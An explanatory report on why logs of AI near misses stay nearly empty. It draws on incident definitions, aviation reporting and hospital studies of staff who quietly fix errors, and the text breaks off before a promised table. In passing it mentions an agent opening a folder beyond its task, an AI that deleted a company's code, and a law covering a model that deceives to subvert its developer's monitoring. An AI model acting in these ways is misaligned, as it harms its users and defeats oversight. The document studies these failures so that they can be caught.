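# Near-miss reporting for AI incidents: why logs stay empty and what changes when staff are asked

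## What counts as a near miss, and how one reaches a log

Near-miss reporting means recording events that could have caused harm but did not, so that someone can remove the cause before harm follows. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have long done this, and researchers and governments now ask whether organisations that build or use artificial intelligence should too. An organisation or public authority usually records near misses in an incident log, along with events that did cause harm.

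Most of what such a log might hold is undramatic. For example, an employee asks an AI system to draft a letter to a client, and the draft cites a court ruling that does not exist. The employee looks the ruling up, finds nothing, deletes the sentence and sends the client a correct letter. The employee has made a quiet correction, meaning they fixed the error without telling anyone who could remove its cause. The AI system may well invent another citation for a colleague next week.

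### Errors, flaws, hazards and incidents

The false citation in the letter is an error, meaning a wrong output or action, whatever its consequences. The system's tendency to invent citations is a flaw, meaning a lasting condition of the software that sometimes produces errors. An error is a near miss if it could have led to harm but did not, so which errors qualify depends largely on what counts as harm.

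The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts an event as an "AI incident" only if harm has occurred. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits the term to events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of legal obligations that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The fourth kind includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, so a letter that embarrassed the firm in front of its client would qualify. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that explicitly includes near misses, along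 with risky features of a system's design, training and operating context.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead counts near misses as incidents, because it defines an incident as any event that caused harm or could have caused it. A hazard is a set of properties or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. Once people deploy the system where the harm could happen, the hazard becomes a "situation". Hazards and situations together are "issues", which is roughly what other writers call flaws.

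So the corrected letter is a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under Wei and Heim's. Wei and Heim acknowledge the mismatch and do not claim that their definition is ready for practical use. Anyone comparing two counts of "AI incidents" first has to check which definition each count uses. For the question of why logs stay empty, it is clearer to use "incident" for an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and "near miss" for an event that could have led to harm but did not.

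Databases and laws differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases, accepts "near harm" as well as harm. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents", which must involve realised harm. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is nearly as strict, with one exception, discussed below, that matters for AI agents. Researchers may also remove near misses that a database has accepted. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools three public databases, and for events that appear only in the OECD's monitor, it keeps a record only if it describes harm that occurred.

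The choice of definition determines how much there is to record. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another healthcare estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Wei and Heim apply these figures to AI only on the condition that AI errors follow similar proportions. If they do, limiting a log to harmful events excludes most of the available evidence.

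Flaws and events also come to light in different ways. A developer can find a flaw before any event occurs, by testing the model or paying people to attack it. A near miss happens when a system is in real use, and the person best placed to see it is often the one using the system. Reporting the flaw does not replace reporting the event. A programmer can often patch a security hole, but AI safety failures are probabilistic and, as Wei and Heim note, harder to fix in the model itself. Only the events can show how often the false citations turn up and in what sort of work.

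### Caught and lucky near misses

Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that ends without harm "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control". This definition covers two different cases. In a caught near miss, a person or a check intervenes, so someone or something registers the event. The employee might look up the ruling and delete it, or, in Wei and Heim's own example, social media platforms might remove a political deepfake before it spreads. In a lucky near miss, the employee sends the letter without checking, the client never looks up the ruling either, and no harm follows. The harm was avoided by chance, and possibly nobody will ever know.

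Any method that relies on asking people can find only what somebody noticed. An interviewer who talks to the employee on Friday may well hear about the deleted citation, but someone has to check the sent letters to find the one that went out unnoticed.

A lucky near miss can come to light later, when the employee reopens the file for another purpose and spots the false ruling, and an interviewer can then learn of it. Conversely, an automated filter may catch and block a bad output without anyone knowing, leaving only a machine record. People also catch some errors more easily than others. An invented ruling is easy to expose because a search returns nothing, while a real ruling that the draft subtly misdescribes is much harder to spot, and perhaps more dangerous. A collection of caught near misses will therefore lean towards errors that are easy to expose, however willing the staff are to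 talk.

### Hard cases

Suppose a firm has an editor read every AI draft before it goes out, and the editor strikes out a wrong figure. The review worked as designed, but taken literally, the definition still makes this a caught near miss, since the error could have caused harm if the editor had overlooked it. Yet if editors file a report for every correction, the log fills with routine work, and Wei and Heim warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful use swamp the system. It is probably sensible to decide separately whether an event is a near miss and whether it needs a written report. The firm could count every such correction as a near miss but simply tally the ordinary ones, and ask for a written report only when the error was serious or almost got past the editor.

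A wrong answer that nobody would have used is easier to classify. An employee asks a chatbot out of curiosity which year a bridge opened and gets the wrong year. The answer could not have led to harm, so this is an error but not a near miss. It may still be worth passing on as evidence of a flaw.

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, produce a case that is harder to classify. Suppose an agent assigned to tidy one folder opens a second folder it has no reason to open, changes nothing and returns to its task. Nothing is damaged or needs correcting, but this should count as a near miss if the same overreach could plausibly have destroyed or exposed something. Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, and the step from reading the wrong folder to deleting it can be small.

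The law covers only an extreme form of this, far more serious than an agent in the wrong folder. Three of the four categories of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require death, injury or other harm. The fourth, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, applies when a frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

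An AI system may also correct its own error. If the model invents a ruling, checks it against a legal database and replaces it before showing the employee anything, the mistake never left the system. Wei and Heim's wording suggests excluding this case, because a near miss in their sense arises from a system's interaction with its environment and the escape is usually outside the system's control. The OECD's "could plausibly lead" is looser and might include it. If an agent instead emails the letter and recalls it a minute later, the event is a near miss even though no human intervened, because the error had left the system and a client could have read it.

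### From event to entry

Between a near miss and a line in a log stand several steps. The event happens. Someone notices it. That person judges that it is the kind of thing one reports. Then they write it down. Each step loses some of the events that survived the step before, so the expected number of entries is a product:

entries = events × P(noticed) × P(judged reportable, given noticed) × P(written up, given judged reportable)

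In an invented example, an office has 40 near misses a month. Staff notice 70% of them (28), judge 30% of those worth reporting (8.4) and write up 10% of those (0.84). The log gains about ten entries a year from 480 near misses, so the capture rate, the share of events that end up in the log, is 2.1%.

None of the three percentages is absurd on its own, so a log can be nearly empty without a cover-up. If staff noticed all 40 events, the log would still receive only 1.2 entries a month, compared with 8.4 if they instead wrote up everything they already judged reportable.

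A spontaneous report, which a person files on their own initiative, reaches the log only if every step succeeds. Elicited reports, which people give when asked, can avoid most of the losses that occur after someone notices an event. In this office, asking every employee could bring in up to 28 events a month, provided that people remember them and answer frankly, but not the other 12, which nobody saw.

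When real figures replace the invented ones, each percentage has to describe the events that passed the previous step. For example, staff may write up half of the alarming errors and hardly any of the trivial ones. A rate measured on alarming errors would then badly overstate how many entries to expect from an office where most errors are trivial.

Reporting systems can capture most events in the right conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where at least ten other systems add reports to the main one. But a collision with a bird is a distinct physical event that several parties may know about, so it is much less likely to go unrecorded than an AI error that someone deletes from a draft.

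### Three kinds of log

Where an event could be recorded depends on who keeps the log. The log closest to the letter belongs to the workplace that uses the AI system. The staff who report to it know what the letter was for and what harm a false ruling might have done, but they usually know little about why the model produced it.

The AI developer's log has the opposite strengths. Developers run automated classifiers on their systems' inputs and outputs, and later review stored records for failures the classifiers missed. But Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A monitor at the developer's end might flag a suspicious citation, but it would not show whether the employee deleted it or posted it.

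That requires the developer to hear from users, and Wei and Heim found that not every developer offers a channel for reporting harm. People also tend to report problems to the seller rather than the manufacturer. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider in 81% of cases, the manufacturer in 26% and a public authority in 10%. The poll covered ordinary consumer products, but an office that buys AI through an intermediary is in much the same position as those consumers.

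A public authority's log is furthest from the event and usually has the highest threshold. In the conference version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) counted four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. The EU's deadlines are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases, and such a scheme would not cover the corrected letter.

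Channels for reporting milder events are still rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that only around a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The wording of a mandate also affects which incidents companies think they must report. Wei and Heim describe US state data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Under these laws, companies failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

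Public databases differ from all three kinds of log because their editors mostly work from published accounts. The OECD's monitor, for instance, builds its entries from clusters of news articles, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. Near misses that employees fix at their desks don't make the news, so they don't appear in the monitor.

### The aviation model

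Most proposals for AI near-miss reporting start from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since the 1970s and which has received more than two million reports. In *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), the technology-policy researcher Shrishak argues that existing catalogues rely on the media, which report harm once it has happened, whereas aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system collects the events that precede it. Shrishak recommends that AI reporting be voluntary, confidential and quick, and that reporters receive limited immunity from fines. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues quote these recommendations at length in a survey of the field.

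Wei and Heim's framework breaks any such system into seven design choices, which makes it easier to see what copying aviation would involve.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | learning, or accountability for harm | learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | aviation employees, to NASA |
| Type of incident | safety, rights, security | safety |
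| How far the risk has materialised | hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | near misses and, it appears, hazards |
| Enforcement | voluntary or mandatory | voluntary |
| Anonymity | open, confidential, anonymous | confidential; NASA removes identifying details |
| Action after the report | sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | public disclosure |

The choices depend on one another because a system meant for learning needs people to volunteer their own mistakes, and few will do so if the recipient can fine them. Systems that pursue both learning and accountability are therefore rare. Aviation separates the two by sending the reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

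It is uncertain whether the model would work outside aviation. US railways adopted a close copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim expect it to be difficult in AI because developers compete hard and guard technical details, harms spread across many industries, and AI companies have almost none of the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

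ASRS also fits an office poorly because much of what it offers a pilot is protection from punishment. That protection helps someone who has noticed an event and is afraid to report it, but it cannot produce reports of events that nobody noticed. It may also do little for the employee with the letter, who broke no rule and, as far as they can tell, has nothing to report.

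## Why people fix an AI's error and record nothing

When an employee has deleted a ruling the AI invented and sent the letter, the job is done and nobody is waiting for a report. The best evidence on what people do after fixing an error comes from hospitals, where researchers have followed staff through their shifts and asked thousands of them why they don't report. Evidence from workplaces that use AI is more limited, and most of it comes from surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the results.

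### Quiet correction, concealment and workarounds

A correction still counts as quiet if the employee mentions it only to a colleague who can't do anything about the cause.

From outside, hiding an error looks the same as fixing it and moving on. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece for human-resources managers, appears to describe both. One employee has a public AI tool write a delicate message about someone's performance, notices that the draft contains a policy detail the model made up, and corrects it without telling anyone. A colleague gives a chatbot internal company information to save time on an analysis, then deletes the conversation, presumably so that nobody will find it. The first employee may simply have moved on. The writer blames fear and social judgement for both silences, but the first would look the same if the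 employee had felt no fear.

Specialists in hospital safety tend to be more charitable. In PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices says clinicians who fix a problem without reporting it are short of time, and not necessarily hiding anything. Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, reviewed 110 articles on why healthcare staff do or don't report. Of the 748 mentions of barriers they counted, only 5 concerned concealment. People who conceal errors are unlikely to say so in a questionnaire, so the true share is probably higher. The distinction still matters, because a shorter form won't get a report from someone who is hiding an error, but someone who merely moved on may describe it freely if asked.

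An employee who never spots the false ruling hasn't corrected anything, so neither a shorter form nor a kinder manager would produce a report. It is less clear whether a workaround counts as a correction. Suppose the employee stops asking the AI system for case law and looks up rulings by hand. The employee then has no false rulings to delete and no near misses to report, but the flaw still affects every colleague who hasn't learned to avoid it. The Institute treats the need for a workaround as a sign that something is wrong, so a workaround is probably worth recording even when no near miss has occurred.

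### What nurses did during 239 hours of observation

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, then interviewed 12 nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, to see how good hospitals handle things that go wrong.

The observers saw 194 failures, which they divided into problems and errors. A "problem" was a disruption to the nurse's work: something the nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something was in the way. An "error" was a task that someone did wrongly or needlessly, and that information already available in the hospital could have prevented. One nurse, for example, forgot a patient's medication for an entire shift. Problems made up 166 of the failures (86%) and errors only 28, partly because the observers saw the work from the nurse's side, and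 nurses notice when linen is missing but not when they are making a mistake.

Tucker and Edmondson then looked at how nurses responded. In first-order problem solving, the nurse does only what it takes to continue the task. For example, a night-shift nurse who ran out of clean linen took several sets from another unit's supply. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also acts on the cause, for instance by telling the department responsible or suggesting a change to a manager. Even though the researchers counted any behaviour that drew attention to the problem as second-order, only 7% of responses qualified. For the other 93% of problems, the nurses got what they needed and carried on without telling anyone who could have acted on the cause.

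In one of the exceptions, an inexperienced intensive-care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to the oncology floor and left the child on the specialised intensive-care bed. The intensive-care unit soon rang to ask for the bed. The oncology nurse returned it and phoned the unit's nurse manager to explain what had happened, so that it wouldn't happen again. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. Phone calls like this counted among the exceptions, so at most 7% of problems led to a written report, and probably far fewer.

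The hospital study's 93% is at best a guide to what people do after they have noticed an AI error. The invented ruling is the system's error, but to the employee it is more like what the study calls a problem, because it shouldn't be in the draft and the employee didn't put it there. Tucker and Edmondson note that problems carry less stigma than errors, which also fits the employee's situation. But an invented ruling can be overlooked, unlike missing linen. The figure also comes from nurses who were under heavy time pressure more than twenty years ago.

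### Why good fixes hide the cause

The nurses were conscientious. Nine of the ten whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late, by an average of 45 minutes, without extra pay. Tucker and Edmondson argue that competence is a large part of the problem, because a successful fix removes the obstacle and with it the only pressure to do anything more. The people who run the linen supply, for example, never learn that a ward ran out.

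Fixing an error also takes time someone might have spent on its cause. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have removed. Fixing feels good, too. Seven of nine nurses said they were gratified when they found a way around an obstacle.

Three things hospitals value reinforce the habit. Hospitals encourage each nurse to take personal responsibility for solving problems. They staff wards so tightly that nobody has spare time. They also give nurses more independence by withdrawing managers from daily work, which removes the person best placed to take up a problem that began in another department. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone. When nurses did want help, they usually went to someone they knew well rather than to someone who could correct the cause.

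This is an interpretation of what the researchers saw and heard. They did not test whether, for example, a nurse who enjoys fixing things reports less. But the basic mechanism hardly needs a test, and it applies quite directly to AI. A false ruling that reaches the client may prompt a complaint, which leaves a record, but if an employee catches every false ruling, nothing records the flaw.

### The reasons people give

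Observation shows that people stay silent, but researchers mostly learn why by asking them. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia about 19 possible reasons for not reporting. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* reports the answers of 211 cancer-care staff to a similar list. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each reason, and a dash marks a reason that was not on the oncology list.

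| Reason for not reporting | Doctors, South Australia | Nurses, South Australia | Oncology staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I never get feedback | 57.7 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| The form takes too long | 54.2 | 44.1 | 33.6 |
| The incident was too trivial | 51.2 | 41.2 | – |
| I forget when it is busy | 47.3 | 48.1 | 30.8 |
| I see no point in reporting a near miss | 36.0 | 49.0 | – |
| I don't know whose job it is to report | 37.9 | 10.8 | 18.0 |
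| I worry about legal action | 20.7 | 20.6 | 59.2 |
| I don't want to get into trouble | 10.6 | 18.6 | 60.7 |
| I worry about disciplinary action | 8.3 | 18.1 | 49.3 |

**Time.** Writing a report takes several minutes and doesn't help with the task, which is already finished. For *Fix and forget or fix and report* (2015), Hewitt and Chreim interviewed 40 staff in the general medicine department of a Canadian hospital. One nurse described grabbing the wrong bag of intravenous fluid during a hectic shift, noticing and putting it back. Someone had told the nurse to report this as a near miss. "We would drown in paperwork," the nurse said, and may well be right. If staff reported every such slip, they would have less time for patients and the hospital would have more reports than it could read.

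**Some errors seem too trivial or too normal to report.** A normal error may be serious, but it happens so often that people stop seeing it as an event. At the Canadian hospital, requests for scans regularly went missing, which delayed patients' treatment. Staff began delivering the requests by hand, and nobody reported the losses. For *Beyond Blame*, Waring (2005) interviewed 28 specialist physicians in the UK. In a passage that Hewitt and Chreim quote, Waring argues that because doctors consider error inevitable, they come to regard some common mistakes as a routine part of medicine. A flaw that causes errors every day most needs fixing, yet each of those errors is less likely to be reported than a rare and surprising one. Archer and colleagues also found, across their studies, that staff considered frequent incidents too well known to report.

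Staff at the Canadian hospital once injected a patient with short-acting insulin instead of the long-acting kind. They noticed early and checked the patient's blood sugar, which was fine. A resident (a doctor in training) told the interviewers that the mistake didn't need a report because the team had recognised it early and responded properly. An educator at the hospital said that staff don't consider a mistake a near miss if they had a chance to fix it.

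The resident was right that the check worked, but one success shows only that this team caught this mistake on this day. To know how reliable the check is, the hospital would need to know how often the mistake occurs and how often it gets through, and it can't work out either figure if staff don't record the mistakes they catch.

**Staff are often unsure what counts.** The same hospital asked for reports of any circumstance in which medical care harmed or might have harmed a patient. That covers almost everything, so staff decided for themselves what to report, and the educator said there was no agreement on what a near miss is. Uncertainty about which events qualify came up 31 times in the studies that Archer and colleagues reviewed. Evans and colleagues found that only 42% of staff thought they should always report a medication error caught before it reached the patient. Office staff have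 probably had less instruction on this than nurses, and the main published definitions of an AI incident also differ.

Lack of feedback was the most common complaint among both doctors and nurses in South Australia. A nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study recalled that colleagues used to suggest changes, and added: "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, staff who had filed reports complained most often that nothing changed as a result (19 mentions). They mentioned missing feedback 12 times and blame or fear only seven times.

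People can be disappointed by the response to a report only after they have made one. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* found that trainee doctors who had filed reports more often complained of the time reports took and the lack of feedback. Those who had never filed one were less familiar with the system, had not seen senior doctors use it, and more often found the idea of reporting mentally burdensome. In South Australia, 89% of the nurses had filled in at least one report, so they were describing a system they knew. Most people who use AI at work have probably never reported an AI error. Poor feedback can't explain why they haven't started, but it could explain why a new log gets a few entries and then no more.

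The surveys disagree sharply about fear of blame. In South Australia, fears of discipline and of getting into trouble ranked near the bottom of the list of reasons for not reporting, while among the oncology staff getting into trouble ranked first. The questionnaires are similar enough that wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Circumstances may explain more of it, since the South Australian system gave statutory immunity to people who reported. Evans and colleagues also warn that some staff may have played down their fears in case someone identified them, even though the survey was anonymous.

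In the wider literature, fear accounts for 161 of the 748 mentions of barriers that Archer and colleagues counted, more than any other category. Aljabari and Kadhim (2021) reviewed 30 studies in *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* and found that fear of consequences was the most reported barrier, at 63%, with lack of feedback at 27%. These counts partly measure what researchers chose to ask about, and a reason can come up in many studies without having much effect on behaviour.

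A recent survey suggests that fear and effort can both strongly deter reporting in the same workplace. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at a large Chinese hospital. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, 69% had reported none. Fear of blame deterred 63% of all the nurses, lack of time 57% and fear of damaging relationships 56%. Only 23% said they received feedback after reporting a near miss.

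### What is different about AI

Correcting an AI draft is routine work, whereas a nurse who picks up the wrong bag has briefly departed from routine. An employee might make thirty changes to a letter, such as shortening it, softening the tone and fixing a date, and deleting the false ruling is just one of them. Often the employee doesn't edit the text but asks the system to try again, and the error disappears from the screen before anyone has thought about what it was. Nobody considers whether to report the error, so it is lost at the step where someone would have to judge it reportable.

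This argument rests on how the work is done, and the hospital findings on routine errors support it only indirectly. Surveys do suggest that there is plenty to correct. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that 36% of workers surveyed by Tradesafe had come across AI-generated safety documents with outdated requirements, vague instructions, incorrect information or missing steps. Tradesafe, a workplace-safety company, has a commercial interest in the subject.

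The cause of an AI error is also further away. When linen runs out, the department responsible is usually in the same building, but an invented ruling comes from a model that another company trained. An employee may reasonably doubt that a note to the office manager will ever reach that company. The report would still have some use even if the model never changed, because the office manager could warn colleagues or stop using the tool for legal research.

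The most important difference is that reporting an AI error reveals that the worker used AI. Everyone knows that nurses hang intravenous fluids, so a nurse who reports choosing the wrong bag admits only that mistake. An office worker who reports that an AI made up a court ruling may also be admitting to using an unapproved tool, or to giving the AI a task that their manager thought they did themselves.

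Many employees seem to have something to admit about their use of AI. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, surveyed employees with the University of Melbourne in 2025. According to UNLEASH, 57% had concealed their use of AI, 66% had relied on its output without properly checking it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of it. If these figures describe the same respondents, at least 13% both hid their use of AI and made mistakes because of it, since 57 and 56 add up to 113. The 66% figure also suggests that many people skip the check at least some of the time, which weakens the idea that a corrected error proves the checks work. UNLEASH also cites a finding by Microsoft, which sells AI tools for offices, that 52% of people who use AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for important tasks.

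Another vendor, Writer, which sells an AI platform to large companies, surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten employees didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation, but 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns. The survey also found that 16% of employees were using AI systems that their employer had explicitly banned.

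These answers need some care because Writer sells an approved AI tool and benefits if companies worry about unapproved ones. The question about retaliation also concerned harmful or unethical behaviour, which is much more serious than a wrong citation that the employee has already deleted. An employee might be afraid to tell the company that its recruitment tool is biased but comfortable mentioning the citation. So the survey is decent evidence that fear keeps some serious AI problems out of the log, but weak evidence about errors that employees quietly fix.

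Admitting to AI use may make others trust the work less, even where the rules allow it. In Tradesafe's survey, 67% of frontline workers said they would trust a safety policy less if they learned that AI had helped write it. They were predicting their own reactions, and they might react less strongly to a real document that looked sound. But an employee who expects distrust has a reason to keep quiet even if that expectation is wrong. Tradesafe also found that 82% of workers had no formal policy at work on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Without such a policy, the person who reports an error could easily be held responsible for it.

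### Blame or burden

Fear of blame and the effort of reporting call for different remedies, and a company could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time. It could make the log anonymous but keep the long form, or keep names but cut the form to one line. Some people may also record nothing because they never thought of the correction as an incident worth reporting, and neither change should do much for them.

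| Why people stay silent | If the log becomes anonymous | If the form shrinks to one line |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | more reports, especially of the writer's own mistakes and of banned tools | little change |
| Effort | little change | more reports, especially of small and frequent errors |
| The correction never seemed like an event | little change | little change |

The kinds of errors staff report are as informative as the number of reports. If an anonymous log fills with reports of citations invented by the approved tool, fear was probably not the reason staff did not report them before.

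In the invented office from the previous section, staff noticed 28 of the 40 near misses each month but thought only 8.4 were worth reporting. A perfect form, anonymous and effortless, might get all 8.4 into the log, ten times as many as before, but the log would still miss 79% of the near misses. The other 19.6 that staff noticed would stay out unless the form also changed what staff thought was worth reporting.

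Hospitals have tried short forms. Fab NHS Stuff's *shortened incident reporting form promoting open reporting culture* describes a department that replaced a computer form with an orange slip that takes a minute to fill in. Reports rose about fourfold in January. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department that built its own reporting system. Physician reports then rose from 81 in 2009 to 561 in 2012.

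The burden explanation predicts both results, but other factors may have contributed to them. The first department also collected its slips several times a day to protect confidentiality, so staff may have felt safer reporting as well as less burdened by it. The second introduced its system as part of a wider quality programme. Neither had a comparison group, and novelty may partly explain a jump in the first month.

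In the Chinese survey, Li and colleagues compared nurses who had reported a near miss with those who had seen one and reported nothing, adjusting for workload and other differences. Each standard-deviation increase in agreement that reporting was easy was associated with 1.71 times the odds of having reported. Time pressure during operations had no clear association with reporting after the adjustment. An awkward form may therefore deter people more than a busy day does, although nurses may also find a form easier because they have already used it. The survey can't show whether difficulty of reporting deters people more than fear of blame, because its index of barriers combines fear of blame with lack of time and the belief that nothing will change.

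Why employees don't report an AI's error probably depends on whether the tool was approved. An employee using an approved tool didn't make the error, broke no rule and has little to fear, so they are more likely to stay silent because reporting takes effort or the error seems trivial. Reporting an error from a banned tool means admitting to breaking a rule, and a shorter form doesn't remove that risk. Even a one-line form should ask which tool produced the error, since that is the most useful detail after what went wrong, but someone who used a banned tool can't safely answer. A company could check this explanation by comparing how often the two groups report, but it would need to know who uses banned tools.

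## What an empty log does and does not show

If employees correct AI errors without telling anyone, a manager can't tell from an empty incident log alone whether the AI system made no dangerous errors or nobody recorded them. The manager would also need to know the capture rate, which is the share of these events that reach the log. To measure it, someone has to count the events by another method and compare that count with the log.

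Most of the careful counts come from hospitals, where people also act on what the logs contain. In 2012 HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, found that hospital administrators relied heavily on their incident systems to identify problems. Regulators in England have used incident reports to assess how safe individual hospitals are, as Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*

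### Checking hospital logs against an audit

For *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), Westbrook, Li and colleagues audited 3,291 patient records at two large teaching hospitals in Sydney. They looked for prescribing errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, and for signs in the record that staff had noticed them. Separately, observers watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. The researchers then checked which of the errors appeared in the hospitals' incident systems.

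The audit found 12,567 prescribing errors, and staff had reported 1.2 in every 1,000 of them, or about 15 in all. Most of the errors were minor, but 539 were likely to harm a patient. According to Macquarie University, where Westbrook works, the records showed that staff had noticed 118 of these (21.9%), but they had reported only seven (1.3%).

These figures separate the errors staff didn't notice from those they noticed but didn't report. Staff noticed about 22% of the serious errors and reported about 6% of those they noticed. If they had reported every serious error they noticed, the hospitals would have received 118 reports instead of seven, but the log would still have lacked the other 421. Staff may have noticed some of those 421 without writing anything in the patient's record. If so, they noticed more than 22% of the serious errors and reported less than 6% of those they noticed.

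Nurses made at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in 2,043 (27.4%) of the doses that observers watched, and nobody filed a report about any of these errors.

Li and Westbrook later worked on *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024), a similar study of 7,785 patient records and 5,137 doses at two Australian children's hospitals. The table compares the results, although the two studies defined errors slightly differently.

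| | Adult hospitals | Children's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors found by audit | 12,567 | 11,302 |
| Share that staff reported | 0.12% | 0.32% |
| Potentially serious prescribing errors | 539 | 2,224 |
| Share that staff noticed | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| Share that staff reported | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Reports of the medication errors that observers saw | 0 | 0 |

Even errors that caused harm were often missing from the log. At the children's hospitals, 40 of the prescribing errors harmed a child. Staff noticed seven of these and reported four. Observers also saw 144 harmful errors in giving medication, none of which appeared in the log.

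Of the two adult hospitals in the Sydney study, the one with more incident reports had the lower rate of prescribing errors. Two hospitals are far too few to show that frequent reporting goes with safer care, but the result does show that a manager can't rank workplaces by counting their reports. If one office logs ten AI errors and another logs none, staff in the second may simply report less.

### Harm is easier to record than a near miss

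The latest US figures concern harm, which is harder to overlook than an error that caused none. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), HHS OIG asked hospitals whether their incident systems or any other monitoring had captured harm events it had already identified among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Inspectors traced 299 events at 154 hospitals and received information on 266, of which the hospitals had missed 49%, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review).

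The hospitals had definitely captured 94 of the 266, or 35%. It was apparently unclear whether they had captured about another 16%, so the true capture rate is between 35% and 51%. Even 35% is a large improvement on the inspector general's 2012 report, in which hospitals had captured 14%.

For 46% of the missed events, staff said that no harm had occurred, only a known complication or side effect. HHS OIG attributes this to narrow definitions of harm. Staff at the Canadian hospital gave a similar explanation for lost scan requests, which had become too normal to report, but the events HHS OIG studied had hurt patients. An office that regards invented citations as a known limitation of its AI system could end up with an empty log for the same reason.

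These percentages cannot be applied directly to AI. An auditor can find a wrong dose years later because it is still on the patient's chart, but when an employee deletes a false ruling from a draft, usually no evidence remains. An auditor who checked the finished letters would find only the false rulings that nobody caught, which staff could not have reported. To measure how many caught near misses reach the log, a firm would also need to keep the original drafts. There seems to be no published capture rate for an AI log at an ordinary workplace. The broad pattern probably still applies, with staff missing many errors and reporting only a few of those they notice.

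### What an empty month is worth

With a capture rate in hand, it is possible to say how much an empty log proves. Suppose near misses happen independently of one another, at an average of L a month. The number in any one month then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. If each near miss has the same probability c of reaching the log, the number of entries also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of cL. The chance of a month with no entries is

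P(no entries) = exp(−cL)

An office with an average of 30 near misses a month and a capture rate of 2.4% can expect 0.72 log entries a month. The chance of an empty month is then exp(−0.72), or about 49%. The 2.4% is illustrative, but it is somewhat higher than the rate at which the Sydney hospitals captured serious prescribing errors.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the average number of near misses per month when a month's log is empty. By the usual 95% standard, the manager can rule out any average that would produce an empty month less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−cL) to 0.05, where c is the capture rate and L is the limit, gives L = ln(20)/c, or roughly 3/c. With a capture rate of 2.4%, the limit is about 125 near misses a month.

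The next table repeats both calculations for some of the capture rates that researchers have found elsewhere.

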